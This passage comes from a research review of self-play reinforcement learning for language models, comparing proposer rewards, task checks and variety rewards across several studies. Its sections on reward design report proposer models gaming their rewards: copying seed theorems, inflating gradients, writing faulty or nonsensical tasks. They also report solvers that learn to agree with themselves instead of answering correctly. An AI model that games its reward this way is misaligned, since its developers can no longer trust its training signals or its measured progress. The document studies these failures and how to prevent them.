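This reliability took a lot of computing. A full run of 200 steps included 3,200 short training runs and occupied 32 GPUs for 48 to 60 hours, roughly 1,500 to 1,900 GPU-hours. As a control, Sundaram and colleagues trained a solver on the hard MATH problems alone with four times as many attempts per problem, which raised its score from 9.6 to 12.4 per cent. But training one solver normally took about 96 GPU-hours, and four times that is still only about a quarter of what SOAR used.

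### Estimating the gain from gradients

*CompassPlay* starts from the quantity that SOAR measures and asks what one small training step would do. Let L_ref be the solver's average loss on solutions to the reference problems, and let g be the gradient of its loss on a verified solution to a proposed task. The value of the task is the fall in reference loss after a step along −g:

U = L_ref(θ) − L_ref(θ − ηg)

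This is a form of target prediction gain, so the same first-order approximation applies for a small step:

U ≈ η g · g_ref

where g_ref is the gradient of L_ref and the error is of order η². The program recalculates both gradients as the solver changes, so the reward follows the solver's current needs.

The dot product grows with the length of g as well as with its alignment with the reference. Suppose the reference gradient has length 1. A task whose gradient has length 10 and lies at 80 degrees to it scores 1.74, while a task with length 1 at 30 degrees scores only 0.87. A proposer trained on the dot product could therefore raise its reward by writing tasks that produce large gradients. CompassPlay divides by both lengths:

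cos(g, g_ref) = g · g_ref / (‖g‖ ‖g_ref‖)

The same two tasks now score 0.17 and 0.87. The cosine estimates whether a task moves the solver in the right direction, but not how far. This loses some information, because a larger gradient in a useful direction would lower the reference loss more.

*CompassPlay* compared the two scores in a pair of runs with the same random seed. Average accuracy over the last quarter of training was higher with the cosine than with the dot product: 58.3 per cent against 56.0 on coding, and 48.1 against 45.2 on mathematics. The dot product was ahead on mathematics for much of the run, and the cosine overtook it only around step 160 of 200. One pair of runs isn't enough to show that this pattern would repeat.

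Both of those runs used gradients estimated from the solver's rewards, whereas the main method uses gradients of the loss on known correct solutions. Reward-based gradients match the solver's training more closely, but they are noisier and require more sampling. With reward-based gradients on both sides, 200 steps took 161 GPU-hours instead of 93, and final accuracy was lower.

### What alignment added in coding

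The main experiment used Absolute Zero's coding tasks, with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B as both proposer and solver. The reference was a fixed set of 32 mathematics problems with solutions, which the proposer never saw. The solver still trained only on coding tasks. The table shows average accuracy on three coding tests and five mathematics tests over steps 150 to 200, with standard deviations across runs.

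| Reward for the proposer | Runs | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any self-play | – | 46.6 | 40.5 |
| None | 1 | 55.0 | 48.0 |
| Difficulty | 3 | 56.9 ± 0.7 | 47.7 ± 1.1 |
| Gradient alignment | 3 | 58.4 ± 0.2 | 50.4 ± 2.9 |

Rewarding alignment beat rewarding difficulty by 1.5 points on coding and 2.7 on mathematics, and had the higher average on all eight tests. If the runs are treated as independent, the coding gain is about 3.5 times its standard error and the mathematics gain only 1.5 times, so chance could explain the mathematics gain. The alignment reward also used 32 solved mathematics problems, which the difficulty reward did not. The comparison therefore doesn't show how a difficulty reward would do if it could also use those problems, for example to reject irrelevant tasks.

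The run without a proposer reward matched the run with the difficulty reward on mathematics. On MATH500, one of the five mathematics tests, it scored 66.1 per cent, higher than either run with a proposer reward. Its proposer still changed as the solver learned, because the two shared parameters. The result suggests that much of the improvement on mathematics came from practice on checked coding tasks, regardless of the proposer's reward.

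Calculating the gradients lengthened each training step from 163 to 222 seconds. At equal computing time, alignment had little or no advantage over the difficulty reward for most of the run. It was behind by 1.8 points on coding and 0.5 on mathematics after 40 GPU-hours, and ahead by 1.0 and 0.7 after 69 GPU-hours. The table shows larger gains because it compares equal numbers of steps, and alignment used about a third more computing for the same number of steps.

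*CompassPlay* also reports a single run of SOAR on the same model. After 20 steps and 109 GPU-hours, the model scored 42.2 per cent on coding and 33.2 per cent on mathematics, below the untrained model. This is weak evidence against measured gain because no public code for SOAR was available, the reimplementation differed from the original in five ways, and it ran for only a tenth as many steps.

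### Copying the reference

A second experiment exposed a serious weakness in gradient alignment. The tasks were theorems in Lean, a language in which a program can check proofs. The proposer received a seed, a theorem the solver had already proved, and wrote a new conjecture based on it. Because there was no outside set of reference solutions, the gradient for the seed's proof served as the reference.

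A copy of the seed has almost the same gradient as the seed, so the cosine between the two gradients is close to 1. The reward then compares an example with itself, much as prediction gain does. The solver could prove the seed but might still fail some of its eight attempts at the copy, so the copy could also pass the difficulty filter.

*CompassPlay* measured copying with the Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words and symbols that two statements share divided by the number that appear in either. By iteration 75, 96 per cent of the eligible conjectures had a similarity above 0.8 to their seed. With the difficulty reward, the share had fallen below 1 per cent by iteration 40. In a separate check at iteration 39 that ignored the names of theorems and variables, 77.5 per cent of the conjectures were exact copies.

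The remedy was to multiply the reward by a novelty factor:

reward = cos(g, g_ref) × (1 − J)

A renamed copy with a cosine of 0.95 and a similarity of 0.9 now receives a reward of about 0.10, while a new theorem with a cosine of 0.40 and a similarity of 0.3 receives 0.28. With this reward function, the copy rate stayed below 0.5 per cent from iteration 60 to 150.

A proposer could defeat the factor by rewording a theorem so heavily that few symbols match. This had not happened much when *CompassPlay* checked at iteration 40, since only 1.0 per cent of conjectures were copies with only the names changed. A later check would be more informative, because a longer run gives a proposer more time to find such a trick.

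The next table shows what each part of the reward contributed. The gain is how many more target theorems were solved, on average, than with the difficulty reward, at checkpoints from iteration 15 to 115.

| Reward | Copies at iteration 115 | Gain over the difficulty reward |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment alone | 71% | +3.1 |
| Novelty alone | 0% | −7.9 |
| Alignment × novelty | 0% | +13.6 |

The combined reward took 93 iterations and 2,787 GPU-hours to reach the coverage that the difficulty reward reached after 150 iterations and 4,652 GPU-hours. At iteration 150 the combined reward's lead was small, with 2,031 of 3,323 theorems against 2,010, and each method was run only once.

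Rewarding alignment alone led to slightly more solved theorems than rewarding difficulty, even though most of the resulting conjectures were copies. The solver attempted every unsolved target in every iteration, so it could solve more theorems without useful conjectures. The number of solved theorems is therefore a rather insensitive test of the proposer.

Keeping the reference out of the proposer's prompt is a simpler precaution. Sundaram and colleagues saw proposers copy seed questions in early trials and left such questions out of SOAR's prompt. The coding version of *CompassPlay* also hid its reference problems and did not need a novelty factor.

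### Tasks without a right answer

Difficulty rewards create a different temptation, since a task can look hard because it is faulty. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Self-Play*, warn that proposers trained to produce tasks of medium difficulty often write ill-posed or unsolvable ones. Their reward is

valid × (1 − 2|s − ½|)

where "valid" is 1 if the task passes its checks and 0 otherwise. However difficult a rejected task appears, it earns nothing from this formula.

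In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a check matters more than the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base to write short Python programs and predict what they print. The check admitted a program to the training pool only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice. Without the check, any response in a readable format entered the pool.

They also varied the rewards. The solver earned reward either for matching the actual program's output or for agreeing with its own other attempts. The proposer always earned 1 − s, with s calculated from either the actual output or the output the proposer had claimed. The table gives the solver's final accuracy in per cent, which started at about 14.

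| Basis of the proposer's reward | Basis of the solver's reward | With the check | Without the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual output | Actual output | 71 | 0.2 |
| Actual output | Agreement | 67 | 0.2 |
| Claimed output | Agreement | 67 | 0.7 |
| Claimed output | Actual output | Not tested | 0.6 |

With the check, even a solver rewarded only for agreement improved greatly. Without it, every combination collapsed. Solvers rewarded for agreement learned to give the same answer every time, and within about 200 steps they agreed on almost every task but got almost none right. Solvers rewarded for matching the program's actual output failed because the pool filled with programs whose output depended on chance or on details of the computer, so there was no stable answer to learn.

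To separate these causes, Pu and colleagues repeated the test in a small artificial language in which every accepted expression has exactly one integer as its answer. Without the check, solvers rewarded for agreement still collapsed, with accuracy falling from about 53 per cent to 38 or 18, while those rewarded for matching the actual output stayed near their starting accuracy. This result narrows the paper's conclusion that no reward it tested was sufficient without the check. A correct reward can prevent collapse if the language itself rules out ambiguous tasks, although it did not clearly improve accuracy in this test.

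They also found that rewarding the proposer using actual outputs sped up the collapse in Python when the solver was rewarded for agreement. They suggest that clean, well-structured programs make it easier for the solver to settle on one answer. In the artificial language, however, the solver ended up worse when the proposer used its own claimed outputs, so giving the proposer better information doesn't always make the outcome worse.

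A check that lets through a few faulty programs can look harmless. When Pu and colleagues admitted each faulty program with a probability of 5 per cent, accuracy fell only from 67.4 to 66.8 per cent, but the gap between the solver's agreement and its accuracy on the training tasks grew from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy was still 65.1 per cent when the probability was 20 per cent, but only 0.4 per cent when it was 40 per cent. Even then, an average over a broader set of tests remained slightly above its starting value, so a developer who watched only that average would have missed the collapse.

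Another run used a strict check for 150 steps and then introduced the 5 per cent leak. Accuracy at step 450 was 42.0 per cent, compared with 67.4 per cent when the check was strict throughout. The same leak had done little harm when it was present from the start, so either its effect depends on when it is introduced or results vary considerably between runs.

### Checking tasks when no program knows the answer

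Running Python code can't be used to check whether a word problem makes sense. OpenSIR, a system by Kwan and colleagues, works without an outside checker. It treats the solver's most common answer as correct and uses the share of attempts that agree with it as the success rate. The proposer's reward for difficulty is highest when this share is 0.7 and zero when it is below 0.5 or above 0.9.

Kwan and colleagues tested lower minimum shares with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which scored 25.6 per cent on seven mathematics tests before training. They counted a task as valid if GPT-5's most common answer matched OpenSIR's.

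| Minimum share of agreeing attempts | Valid tasks | GPT-5's success rate | Solver's accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70.8% | 89.8% | 29.6% |
| 0.3 | 52.3% | 81.4% | 27.8% |
| 0.1 | 42.3% | 78.3% | 26.0% |

Lowering the minimum agreement to get harder tasks made them somewhat harder for GPT-5 but much more often invalid, and nearly all the benefit of training disappeared. But the stricter minimum excludes good problems that the solver rarely gets right.

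*Skill Self-Play* combines agreement with more specific checks. The proposer draws on a library of "skills", each with instructions, examples and checking programs for one kind of task. A task written with a skill must have the right format, pass the skill's checks, and have a stated answer that matches the solver's most common answer. The last condition again rejects correct tasks that the solver usually gets wrong.

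On tests of tool use, in which a model must call the right software function with the right inputs, Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 60.2 per cent before training. Its score rose to 64.1 with ordinary self-play, 66.7 with skills, and 64.4 when the initial skills were left unchanged. The benefit of skills was much larger for Ministral-3-8B, which rose from 20.7 to 63.6 per cent with them. Without them it reached only 20.8, because it couldn't write enough valid tasks. All of these training methods filtered out invalid tasks, so the differences between them show the value of guiding the proposer, not of the filter.

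Another approach makes the proposer show that a task is possible. In *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026), the proposer completes its own task in a simulated environment and records the resulting state as the solver's target. For planning and scheduling problems, *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives no reward unless standard optimisation software finds a solution. It then rewards features of the problem's structure, such as constraints that share variables, which worked better than rewarding based on success rates.

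### Keeping the tasks varied

A valid task can still teach nothing new. In Pu and colleagues' runs with a strict check, fewer than 1 per cent of the proposer's tasks eventually entered the training pool. The solver learned quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly by reusing earlier tasks until about step 440. After that it stopped improving, and loosening the check didn't help.

OpenSIR therefore rewards the proposer for variety as well as difficulty. The variety reward increases with the distance between a new problem's embedding and the nearest embedding of any earlier problem. Starting from the single problem "What is 1+1?", the proposer covered 5,914 mathematical concepts with this reward and 3,328 without it. The solver's accuracy was 29.6 per cent with the reward and 26.8 per cent without it, so the reward accounted for more than two-thirds of the gain from training.

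Kwan and colleagues also ran Absolute Zero and R-Zero on models that had already received extensive further training. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the two systems raised the mathematics average by 1.1 and 1.6 points, respectively, compared with 4.0 for OpenSIR. On Qwen3-8B, they lowered it by 2.0 and 2.7 points, while OpenSIR raised it by 2.4. A sample of 50 R-Zero problems covered only a few topics despite the repetition penalty. OpenSIR differs from both systems in several ways, so the test without the variety reward is better evidence that variety helps than these comparisons.

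A proposer can also exploit a reward for variety, since nonsense is often unlike anything written before. The poor result for novelty alone in *CompassPlay* suggests that such a reward also needs a validity check and some measure of usefulness. *Explorer-Zero* rewards the number of subtasks and the number of different kinds of action, and a proposer could inflate either. Liu and colleagues therefore don't reward a repeated subtask, which they define as one that makes the same change to the environment and has a similar description.

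### How much does training the proposer add?

These safeguards would be less necessary if an untrained proposer worked as well as a trained one. Three of the studies tested this, and the table shows average accuracy in per cent.

| Test | Before self-play | Proposer not trained | Proposer trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| *OpenSIR*, mathematics | 25.6 | 25.9 | 29.6 |
| *Skill Self-Play*, tool use | 60.2 | 64.6 | 66.7 |
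| *CompassPlay*, coding with the difficulty reward | 46.6 | 55.0 | 56.9 |
| *CompassPlay*, mathematics with the difficulty reward | 40.5 | 48.0 | 47.7 |

Training the proposer was essential in OpenSIR, where the fixed proposer's tasks varied widely in difficulty and no outside program checked the answers. It added much less in the other two systems, which both had stronger checks. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) similarly notes that training the proposer brings no substantial improvement over training only the solver. It attributes the eventual plateau to the proposer's limited ability.
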